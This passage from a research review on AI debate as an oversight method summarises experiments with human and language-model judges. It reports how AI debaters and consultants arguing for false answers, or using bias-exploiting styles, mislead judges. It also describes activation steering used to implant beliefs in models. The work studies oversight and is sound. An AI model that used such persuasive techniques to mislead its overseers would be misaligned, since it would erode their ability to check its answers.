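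The passport calculation shows why both conditions matter. If Bob misses one flaw in twenty, his silence raises the judge's belief in Alice's claim from 5 to 50 per cent. If he misses six in twenty, his silence should raise it to only about 14 per cent. In the study by Khan and colleagues, poor use of evidence contributed to the honest debater's loss in about 8 per cent of all debates, and honest debaters presumably made similar mistakes in debates they won. This suggests that judges would have been unwise to treat an honest debater's silence as proof, although the 8 per cent figure isn't quite the rate at which honest debaters missed rebuttals.

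Judges also have to learn how often an unanswered claim is false. Michael and colleagues gave judges the right answer after every debate, which let the judges work this out. A judge who uses debate on questions that nobody else can answer won't get that feedback.

### When one side changes its style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much presentation matters, which labelling past mistakes can't establish. It changed the style of one side's speeches in debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most suspected. Each side spoke three times, first describing the scene, then making its accusation, and finally giving a rebuttal.

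For each story, Liu and colleagues produced one plain debate and 16 in which they rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a common weakness in human judgment. Some rewrites were longer or sounded more technical, while others used faulty reasoning or kept returning to facts from the opening. The evidence in the story stayed the same, but the longer versions added one supporting reason. The rewritten side was right in half of the rewritten debates.

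Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. The share of judges who sided with the first speaker was 66.9 per cent when that speaker had the manipulated style and 49.7 per cent when the second speaker had it. Liu and colleagues report half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), as the average shift towards the manipulated side. The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant alone, as only about 75 people judged each technique, and there was no evidence that any technique worked better than another.

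The shift may depend on which speaker had the manipulated style. In the plain debates, 70.8 per cent of judges sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker had that style. Almost all of the average shift therefore seems to come from debates in which the second speaker had it. Only 72 judges assessed the plain debates, so this difference between speakers could easily be chance.

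The way Liu and colleagues chose the debates probably made the effect larger. They first showed every rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They rewrote the rest until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore apply to speeches that had already swayed a model, and ordinary speeches in a longer or more technical style might have less effect. But a debater that can test arguments on a model of its judge could select them in the same way, as the debaters did in Khan and colleagues' study.

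The opponent's speeches didn't change either. This isolated the effect of the manipulation, but the opponent was answering the plain version of a speech while the judge read the manipulated one. In a live debate, the opponent could have said that a speech was padded or that its reasoning was faulty. The experiment didn't measure how much that would have helped.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent. But each story kept the same speaking order in all its debates, so these figures compare two stories with two others. The stories differed greatly in difficulty, with accuracy ranging from 29 per cent on one to 72 per cent on another among judges who explained their verdicts. Part of the apparent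 effect of order could come from the culprit being harder to identify in the two stories where the real culprit's accuser spoke second.

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed any bias and on which side. Among those who judged a manipulated debate, 88 people, or 30 per cent, correctly identified the manipulated side. They had sided with it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the rest, but were about as accurate (52 per cent against 51). Since the manipulated side was right half the time, judges who discounted it rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones.

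Judges were asked about bias after they had given their verdict, so voting against a speaker may have made them more likely to call that speaker biased, rather than the other way round. Judges also often reported bias when nobody had introduced any. In the plain debates 49 per cent did so, almost as many as the 55 per cent in the manipulated ones.

Overall, the judges were right about 52 per cent of the time, close to chance, and those who felt most confident were right less than half the time. One of the stories, about a diamond necklace stolen during a party, suggests how an honest case can lose. The thief's pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel wears a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide the necklace. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence such as the heel marks to explain their verdict, 29 were right. Only four of the other 16 were right, and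 many of those who were wrong had focused on the pockets. The observation about the pockets was true, so the honest debater couldn't refute it and could only argue that it mattered less than the marks.

Liu and colleagues didn't compare debate with consultancy, or with reading the story alone, so the low accuracy may be due more to the stories, and to the choice of the most suspicious innocent character, than to debate. Unlike judges in some of the earlier studies, their judges also couldn't ask questions or check quotations.

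### What a verdict leaves out

A judge's verdict may not reflect what the judge believes. Liu and colleagues asked people to name the guilty suspect and paid them for correct answers, which should have encouraged them to say what they believed. Some may still have voted for the better debater. Of the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, 13 discussed only the quality of the debate, and another 28 discussed both that and who was guilty.

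A verdict given after the debate also can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Liu and colleagues' results imply that at least 17 in 100 judges would have given a different verdict if the manipulated style had been on the other side. But possibly none of those judges changed their mind, because they may have had no opinion until they read the debate.

Michael and colleagues asked judges for a probability before the debate began. In 91 per cent of debates the judge started between 45 and 55 per cent, because they hadn't read the story and had no way to guess what happened in it. These judges were forming an opinion from almost nothing, and Michael and colleagues say they didn't test debate on people with strong views. In the two-round experiment, Parrish and colleagues recorded two answers from each judge, but the first came after the opening arguments. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points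 between the two answers. The counter-arguments may have changed almost nobody's answer, or they may have corrected some judges and misled about as many others.

The same difficulty affects the most encouraging result. Khan and colleagues found that people who saw only a question and its two possible answers were right 60 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent for people who judged a debate, but these were separate judgements on different sets of questions. Suppose the same 100 judges had answered before and after a debate, and the number who were right rose from 60 to 88. The debate might have corrected 28 people and affected nobody else's answer, or it might have corrected all 40 who were wrong and misled 12 of the 60 who were right. Anywhere from 28 to 52 judges could have changed their answer to produce the same final score.

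## Human judges measured before and after a debate

Asking the same people before and after a debate shows how many changed their answer and in which direction. Rahman and colleagues did this with claims about COVID-19, a subject most people already had opinions on, and Carro and colleagues with scientific developments that few people know much about. In both studies, judges became more accurate on average, but most of those who began with the wrong answer still had it at the end.

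### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 of them as judges. Half had mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. The sessions covered 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Debaters could cite misinformation as well as reliable sources, and the judges could rely only on the debaters' arguments. Each session lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

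| | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The 15.2 per cent improvement for mainstream judges reported in the paper's abstract is the gap between their final scores under debate (71.1 per cent) and consultancy (55.9 per cent), rather than a gain over time. From before a debate to after it, mainstream judges gained 6.9 points and sceptics gained 7.0. About half of the 15.2 points comes from consultants lowering the mainstream judges' scores.

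The table also gives some reason to doubt how well the study tested strong prior beliefs. Sceptics began almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so a person's general views about the pandemic were a poor guide to their answer to a narrow question on aerosols or antibodies. A debate about whether vaccines work at all might have produced different results.

Mainstream judges changed their answer in 24 per cent of debates, and sceptics in 28 per cent. About 37 per cent of answers were wrong before the debate, so that share would have changed if every debate had led the judge to the right answer. Judges went from wrong to right in about 17 per cent of debates and from right to wrong in about 10 per cent.

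Counting only changed answers misses many shifts in judges' confidence. When Rahman and colleagues took confidence into account, they found that judges moved toward the truth in about 59 per cent of debates. In roughly 43 per cent of all debates, the judge moved toward the truth but kept the same answer, becoming either surer of a right answer or less sure of a wrong one.

Debate's lead over consultancy may be partly due to better or more practised judges. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The rise from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent is less affected because it compares the same judges before and after a debate, although less careful judges might have gained less.

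### Confident judges gained almost nothing

Rahman and colleagues also sorted the debates by how confident the judge was at the start. The pre-debate accuracy figures follow from the other three columns.

| Confidence before the debate | Right before | Right after | Wrong judges who were corrected | Right judges who were misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 57% | 76.7% | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 56% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 20.2% |
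| High (70–100) | 70% | 70.7% | 33.3% | 13.1% |

Judges with low confidence gained about 20 points and those with moderate confidence about 11. Those with high confidence, who account for about half of the debates, gained less than one. Debate changed some of their minds, but it misled nearly as many as it corrected.

The debates seem to have given unsure judges real information. If these judges had just been guessing both times, those who began right would have switched about as often as those who began wrong. Instead, 11.8 per cent of those who began right switched, compared with 61.5 per cent of those who began wrong. The 61.5 per cent figure is rough, because only about 26 debates had a judge who was both unsure and wrong.

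People who reason well would also keep their answers more often when they start out more confident, so this pattern doesn't show that the confident judges were stubborn. Suppose two judges hold the same wrong answer, one with a probability of 60 per cent and the other with 85 per cent. Both hear evidence that is three times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. The first judge should drop to 33 per cent and switch, while the second should drop to about 65 per cent and keep the answer, even though both judges' odds fell by the same factor.

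The confident judges, who rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100, were right 70 per cent of the time. Many of them were therefore overconfident to begin with, and overconfident judges will resist good evidence for too long.

Debate made judges' confidence somewhat more accurate overall. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Judges' scores went from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. Judges therefore began with scores worse than if they had always said 50 per cent, and ended slightly better than that after debate but much worse after consultancy. These scores treat the rating as a probability of being right, which is doubtful for people who used a low number to mean they were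 guessing.

Carro and colleagues also looked for larger gains among less confident judges. These judges gained about 4 points more than confident ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The debate topics were unfamiliar to most people, so a high confidence rating may have reflected a judge's temperament more than their knowledge.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues used ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and pictures of black holes. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound. They then answered a narrower question on the same topic, read a debate about it between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and answered it again. Each debater spoke three times, in no more than 100 words. After exclusions, the study had 507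 participants across five experiments. Each judged only one debate or consultancy, so no one could apply lessons from an earlier debate.

In the main result, the accuracy of 92 judges rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. Of the 54 who began wrong, 19 ended right, and only four of the 38 who began right ended wrong. One in four judges changed their answer, about the same share as in the COVID-19 debates. Among the 80 people who took part in a consultancy instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change easily explained by chance. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, while the debate judges' rose less, from 58 to 68.

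The 16-point gain probably overestimates the effect of debate. These 92 judges started below chance, while the other groups all began at about 50 per cent. In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered the same question again before a later discussion stage. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one (from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent) and by 4 in the other (from 50.5 to 54.3), but neither increase was statistically significant alone. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from about 48 to 59 per cent. This pooled gain of about 10 points is smaller than the original 16, but it is stronger evidence that debate improves accuracy, because a gain of that size among so many judges is very unlikely to be due to chance.

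The judges still ended up wrong about two times in five on questions with two possible answers. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them, so the answer key may be wrong in a few of these cases.

### Debate's advantage is that it misleads fewer people

Comparing final scores doesn't show how debate beats consultancy. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages, and the row for science debates combines the three groups.

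| | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 debates | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19 consultancies | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Science debates | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Science consultancies | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected no larger a share of mistaken judges than consultancy did in either study, but it misled far fewer of the judges who had been right. This is roughly what one would expect from adding an opponent. In a debate, a mistaken judge always hears the case for the right answer, but also hears someone defend the mistake. A consultant argues unopposed, which makes the case easier to accept, but argues for the right answer in half of all consultancies and for the wrong answer in the other half.

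In the consultancies that Rahman and colleagues report, consultants with the right answer persuaded judges who disagreed with them 75 per cent of the time. Consultants with the wrong answer persuaded judges who had been right to give up their answer 51 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent among mainstream judges.

A consultant was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to win over an opposing judge when arguing for the truth as when arguing for a falsehood. This is close to the ratio in the passport example when only the judge looks for a flaw. Being convinced by a consultant is weak evidence that the consultant was right.

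When the consultant supported a judge's initial answer, 19 per cent of the judges who began wrong still ended up right, and 10 per cent of those who began right ended up wrong. The consultant's case may have been so weak that it aroused suspicion, or the judges may simply have thought again. Because people sometimes change their answer when nobody has argued against it, a researcher can't credit every correction in a debate to the debater who argued for the right answer.

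In one published consultancy, a judge raised a good objection but was still persuaded of the wrong answer. The claim was that air conditioning systems carry droplets containing the coronavirus, which the answer key marks as true. The judge initially agreed, with confidence 75, and the consultant argued that the claim was false. The judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that can contain the virus. The consultant granted that they recirculate air but said there was little evidence of anyone catching the disease that way. The judge ended with confidence 100 that the claim was false, explaining that the spread of COVID-19 would have been worse if it were true.

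The judge's objection still held, because droplets can travel through a system whether or not they infect anyone. The consultant had replaced the question with a different one, and the judge accepted the change. An opposing debater would have had good reason to point this out.

### Whether the new belief extends to related questions

A judge who says that a debater was right about one fact may not have changed their mind about the subject. Carro and colleagues tried to measure this by asking another 89 judges one question before the debate and a different one after it. For example, a judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. One side says that the United States banned these flights, which held back an existing market. The other says that the country paid for research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable. The judge then has to say whether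 an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge who now believes that supersonic airliners existed should find this question easier.

Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first question and 58.4 per cent on the second. The 95 per cent interval for the second figure is 49 to 67 per cent, which includes chance accuracy. Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because these judges ended up about as accurate as those who answered the question they had read about. But the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are about equally consistent with complete transfer and no transfer.

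Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the two questions may have differed in difficulty and the debate may have revealed the answer to the second. In the published debate about the ban, one debater describes the Concorde entering commercial service in 1976. A judge who remembers that sentence can work out the answer about the accident without revising any general belief.

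### Confident verdicts, votes and discussions

A developer who can't make every verdict reliable might keep only the confident ones, which would have raised accuracy in the debates about science. Judges in those debates were right 61 per cent of the time overall, 74 per cent when their confidence afterwards was at least 75, and 75 per cent when it was at least 85. The judgements that met the higher threshold made up 28 per cent of the total, and a quarter of them were still wrong.

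This result lies between two earlier ones. Khan and colleagues reached 94 per cent accuracy by discarding less confident judgements, but when Liu and colleagues used detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A confidence threshold may therefore not transfer from one kind of question to another.

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted.

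| | Groups right before | Groups right after |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

These 19-point gains are the largest in the study, but voting accounts for less of them than it seems to. The judges in these groups improved by 13 points individually, and a majority vote exaggerates how far their accuracy is from 50 per cent. If individual accuracy rises from 48 to 61 per cent and the judges' errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority of three rises from 47 to 66 per cent. Part of the extra 6-point gain comes from the vote lowering the starting accuracy.

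For someone who needs a right answer, accuracy after the debate matters more than the change. The majority vote was right 62.5 per cent of the time after the debate, hardly better than the 61 per cent for individuals in an overlapping set of judges. Weighting votes by confidence did slightly better, but the difference after the debate was only two groups out of 72. If the debates had left most individuals wrong, voting would have lowered accuracy, as Voudouris and colleagues warned for errors that most of a jury shares.

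Discussion did not detectably improve judges' accuracy in two experiments. In the first, 127 judges read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after, with six judges switching from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. In the second, 105 judges each discussed the question with two language models assigned to opposite sides. Accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be chance. People who have all read the same debate may have little new to tell one another.

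### Belief that grows because nothing contradicts it

A judge who can't find a flaw in an argument learns little from that if they would have missed one anyway. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that some people seemed to treat their own failure to find a flaw as strong evidence that there was none. They did not test debates in which the two sides reply to each other, but they recorded people's beliefs at three points and asked them to explain those beliefs, so the study is closely relevant to what happens when a judge has no reply left.

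The participants were 106 freelance workers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each of two possible answers to a question, read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave new probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave final probabilities. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Half of the participants also received research suggestions from the same model.

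After the research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong, though they moved further toward right answers than toward wrong ones. They ended up right 73 to 74 per cent of the time, no better than if they had accepted everything the AI told them. The AI's research suggestions didn't help. For the questions the AI got wrong, experts thought that only 39 per cent of its suggestions would have led a layperson to discover the mistake.

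Many participants said they had grown more confident because nothing they found contradicted the answer. One participant, who was judging a wrong answer, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and thought they could have given that answer a probability of 100 per cent.

It can be reasonable to become more confident in an answer after looking for flaws and finding none. Suppose a person starts with 75 per cent confidence in the AI's answer, and that they find a real flaw in 40 per cent of wrong answers and imagine one in 5 per cent of right answers. Their confidence should rise to about 83 per cent if they find nothing and fall to about 27 per cent if they find something. Across all the wrong answers, their average confidence would fall to about 60 per cent, because the large drops outweigh the small rises. A person who knows how good they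 are at finding flaws will always, on average, lose confidence in false answers by looking for them. These participants gained confidence in false answers, which suggests that they overestimated how good they were at finding flaws.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. That may be part of it, but some people were plainly deferring to the AI. One participant couldn't make sense of the legal question and went with the AI because it was usually right. Deferring is sensible when an adviser is right three times in four, but it doesn't protect against the adviser's mistakes, which are what oversight needs to catch.

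Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultants who were wrong half the time, so nobody could do well by trusting them. If an adviser usually told the truth, debate would have to make judges more accurate than they would be by simply trusting the adviser. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues let participants chat with GPT-3.5 and also showed half of them an argument for each answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others and 75 per cent for the model alone. Several rounds of argument might work better, since the second side could then attack the first side's case instead of only stating its own.

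### What an unmoved judge shows

In the COVID-19 debates, 55 per cent of the judgements that were mistaken before the debate were still mistaken afterwards, as were 65 per cent of those in the science debates. A judge who lost the argument but kept the belief may, as in the holiday example, have known a reply that nobody gave, or had good reason to suspect that one existed. The opposing debater may also never have established the objection, in which case there was no refutation to accept.

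The differences matter in practice because they call for different remedies. A more capable debater would help where nobody established the objection. Evidence that the other side rarely misses a flaw would help a judge who suspects there is a reply that nobody gave, but neither remedy would help a judge who is merely stubborn.

Rahman et al., Carro et al. and Recchia et al. do not report whether judges who kept their answer could still reply to the other side. Their figures offer some hints, but they can't show whether these judges were stubborn, heard a weak argument or had reasonable doubts.

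Rahman and colleagues had two language models look for persuasive strategies in the transcripts. Both models found that debaters presented conflicting evidence in about 67 per cent of cases, but pointed out an inconsistency or a fallacy in only 7 or 8 per cent. Conflicting evidence can refute a claim, but it can also leave the judge with two sets of studies and no way to choose between them. So many of the judges who kept a wrong answer may never have faced an objection that refuted it.

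Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a debate became about 10 points more confident on average. If they had found the opposing case strong but insufficient, their confidence should have fallen, so the rise seems to count against the idea that most of them were reasonable doubters. But they had also heard a debater defend their answer, perhaps with arguments new to them, and the judges whose confidence fell furthest had presumably switched answers, which removed them from this group. The rise is therefore compatible with several of these explanations.

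The same uncertainty applies to judges who do change their minds. One published debate was about the claim that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to COVID-19. The claim is false according to the answer key, and the judge initially rated it false, with confidence 53. Debater A cited a British study in which 43 per cent of male donors had plasma rich in antibodies, compared with 29 per cent of female donors. Debater B replied that men's antibodies decline faster. A pointed out that the claim was not about how long the antibodies last, and B never disputed the original figures. The judge wrote that B had shifted the focus and that "Debater A wins hands down," and switched to "true" with confidence 78.

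In this case, the judge's belief changed in line with the debate record. The judge could say which objection had failed and why, and the decision is hard to fault on the arguments presented. The study still counts it as a change from a right answer to a wrong one. The honest debater may have argued badly, or the answer key may be too simple for a claim that depends on when the antibodies are measured. The remark about winning also leaves some doubt whether the judge was reporting a belief or scoring the debate.

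That example is informative only because the judge wrote down a reason. Rahman and colleagues collected a reason in every session, so a researcher could sort these reasons by whether the judge had an answer to the losing side's best point. It would be better to ask each judge, after the debate, to state the strongest argument against their answer, reply to it if they can, and estimate how likely it is that a good reply exists. People who know the subject could then rate the replies.

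Even this would not show whether the objection caused any change that followed. To find out, researchers could show some judges a debate with the decisive objection and others the same debate without it, as Rahwan and colleagues did with their short arguments in Dubai. Since the COVID-19 and science debates have known answers, the comparison would also show how often a refutation moves people toward the truth. Questioning the judges again some weeks later would also be worthwhile, because both studies measured belief as soon as the debate ended, and most of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded within months.

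## Language models as judges of debates

Researchers can't easily give a person a false belief to test whether a debate removes it. With a language model, they can write the belief into the prompt, rerun the same debate with the opposite belief, and repeat this thousands of times. Developers also use models' ratings as training rewards because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so the judge will often be a model. But it is unclear what it means for a model to believe an answer or change its mind about one.

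### What counts as a model's belief

Carro and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on what a belief is in a language model or how to measure one. Their experiments on model judges covered the same science topics as their experiments on people and used several proxies for belief.

The simplest measure of a judge's belief is the answer the model chooses. It is also the crudest, because the commercial models ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time. A judge whose preference for an answer fell from 95 to 55 per cent would still choose it.

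The researchers also asked each judge to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. These ratings can reveal smaller changes in belief, but the model generates them as text, and they needn't match how reliable its answers are. In one condition, the average rating from Google's small model Gemma-3-4B was 94 both before and after the debates, while its accuracy fell from 62 to 28 per cent.

Before a model writes a word, it computes a probability for every possible next word, so anyone running the model can compare the probabilities of "Statement 1" and "Statement 2". If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the log-odds of Statement 1 are ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A debate that lowers the log-odds to 0.4 has weakened the model's preference without reversing it. Carro and colleagues used this measure with three small open models, but the models' answers depended heavily on layout. Much of what looked like a belief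 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was a preference for whichever argument came first. With no belief in its prompt, it was right 83 per cent of the time when the argument for the right answer came first and 42 per cent when it came second.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, applied a stricter test by checking whether a model keeps giving the same answer. They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions five times each, then reworded the questions. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145.

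The last stand-in is a belief that researchers write into the prompt. This can be the judge's own opinion, because a model retains nothing from one query to the next unless the new prompt includes it. In the 2026 experiments, the prompt after each single-judge debate therefore included the judge's earlier answer, so its prior belief was partly text that it read alongside the debate.

### When the debaters know something the judge doesn't

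Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, provided an early baseline for model judges. They had weaker models judge stronger ones on reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, and found that debate beat consultancy. They also had the judge answer the questions directly, with no debate.

Debate improved the judge's accuracy over direct answering mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate helped little, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models trained to answer questions directly.

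These gains came mostly from giving the judges information, as they did for the human judges of debates about hidden stories, so they provide little evidence about whether a debate can change a belief the judge already has.

### Judges with a belief in the prompt

Carro and colleagues tested this with their science debates. The commercial models they used as judges already gave the right answer 85 to 93 per cent of the time before a debate, which left few mistakes to correct. So they wrote a general belief about the topic, either true or false, into each judge's standing instructions and told the judge to respond "authentically from this perspective". After the debate, they told it to rely only on this belief and the debaters' arguments, not its general knowledge. It could revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

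The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after a debate, from 198 judgements for each model and belief.

| Judge | True belief, before | True belief, after | False belief, before | False belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% | 99.5% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 94.9% | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% | 100% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
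| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate made Claude and GPT-5.2 more likely to answer in line with the belief in their prompt, whether it was true or false. With debate, Claude gave ten fewer right answers when the belief was false and four more when it was true, which could be due to chance. But the same pattern appeared in seven other sets of debates, five of them judged only by Claude, though not every change was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's changes were too large to be plausibly due to chance.

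Among the models with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, but it was still right only about one time in five. In the same study, the accuracy of people who held the false general view rose from 20 to 44 per cent.

Claude judges with a false belief moved further toward wrong answers, but their average stated confidence fell from 83 to 80. Confidence also fell for the other four models when they had a belief in the prompt, including in groups that became more accurate. Debate therefore appears to have strengthened Claude's false belief if measured only by answers, but to have slightly weakened it if measured only by confidence.

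Confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right. In the experiments with several judges, the judges were about 10 points more confident in answers that fitted the belief in the prompt, but only 3.5 points more confident in answers that were right. Among judges with a false belief, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 10 to 37 per cent of the time. Keeping only the confident verdicts raised accuracy among people, but it would have discarded a larger share of these judges' right answers than of their wrong ones.

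### Whether the judges were only playing a role

One objection is that these judges never believed the falsehood. Claude answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly without a belief in the prompt and 13 per cent with a false one, and a sentence of instructions can't have erased the information behind its correct answers. It had been asked to answer as someone else would, so it may have failed to update because it was following that instruction. Carro and colleagues accept that part of their result may reflect how models trade off conflicting instructions rather than how they revise beliefs.

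Their data allow a rough test. The counts below come from the published percentages and combine all five models.

| Belief in the prompt | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 115 (37%) | 41 of 865 (5%) |
| True | 60 of 72 (83%) | 12 of 918 (1%) |
| False | 113 of 877 (13%) | 91 of 113 (81%) |

When a judge's first answer conflicted with the belief in its prompt, the judge switched about four times in five, whether toward the correct answer or away from it. Judges rarely switched when their first answer matched that belief. Whether the first answer matched the belief therefore predicted switching much better than whether the answer was correct.

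The debates may have caused this by making the instructions easier to follow. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue from one of the two general beliefs. A judge told in its prompt that supersonic aircraft do not exist might at first accept that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, without noticing the conflict. Then one debater objects, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This makes clear which answer the judge's role requires, so the judge can switch to it without finding the argument convincing as a claim about history.

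Obedience can't explain everything, though. Among answers that fitted the prompt, judges gave up 13 per cent of the false ones but only 1 per cent of the true ones, so the truth still influenced them. Claude also moved more when it heard only one side. After consultancies, with much the same instructions, its accuracy rose from 11 to 21 per cent when the prompt gave it a false belief and fell from 92 to 75 per cent when the prompt gave it a true one. A judge that only obeyed its prompt would not have changed so often. In a debate, one side always defends the belief in the prompt, so an obedient judge can agree with that side. That defence also gives a reasonable judge with a strong prior belief a reason to keep that belief, but not a reason to move further from the truth.

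The judges whose prompts gave them no belief offer a cleaner test, because the prompt hadn't supplied their mistakes. Debate corrected 37 per cent of those mistakes, close to the 35 per cent it corrected among people in the science debates. It misled only 5 per cent of the judges that began right, compared with 16 per cent of people. But so many of the models' answers were right to begin with that the losses nearly cancelled the gains, and the total rose only from 865 right answers to 866, out of 980. Within that total, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a fall too small to rule out chance.

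Carro and colleagues also tried to induce beliefs without instructions, by altering the numbers a model computes as it reads. They first found a direction in those numbers, v, that distinguished a certain persona's answers from the model's usual ones. One such persona was a sceptic with little scientific training and a fear of flying. They then adjusted the model's internal state, h, at eight successive layers:

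h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the state points in the persona's direction. If it is below a threshold τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise, the formula changes nothing. A judge altered in this way has no instruction to obey, so its resistance to a debate would be better evidence of a belief.

On its own, however, the method barely worked on two of the three open models. Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended false answer only 34 and 37 per cent of the time, less often than chance. The method seemed to work on Gemma, which gave the false answer 77 per cent of the time, but it also made Gemma less accurate when the persona was knowledgeable. It may therefore have damaged the model's knowledge instead of giving it a new belief. Training a model on documents that contain the falsehood might be a better test, because the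 prompt would then contain nothing about what the judge should think.

### Judges that imitate particular people

Rahman and colleagues also put beliefs in the prompt but got a much better result. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and other characteristics of their human judges, and the judges' views on the origin of COVID-19, vaccines and masks. These persona judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 per cent when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8 per cent of the time, and people about 70 per cent.

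These judges may have done better because their personas rarely determined the answer. Someone who thinks masks are useless could accept or reject a narrow claim about antibodies. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, wrote each general falsehood to support the wrong answer. The COVID-19 scores measure only the judges' final judgments. GPT-4o may have already known many of the facts, so a high final score doesn't show that a debate changed its beliefs.

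It is also unclear whether the personas made GPT-4o judge more like the people it was imitating. After debates, persona judges agreed with the human judges 66.1 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 67.9 per cent for judges without personas. Two judges who are right about 78 and 70 per cent of the time would agree on about 61 per cent of true-or-false questions even if their mistakes were unrelated, so most of the agreement could come from both being right fairly often. A developer can't safely predict how a debate would affect sceptical people by asking a model to play them.

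### Panels that follow their majority

If one model judge is unreliable, several might correct each other. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven judges and gave some a true belief and the rest a false one, so that one group outnumbered the other by one. After reading a debate, the judges exchanged arguments and then gave final verdicts.

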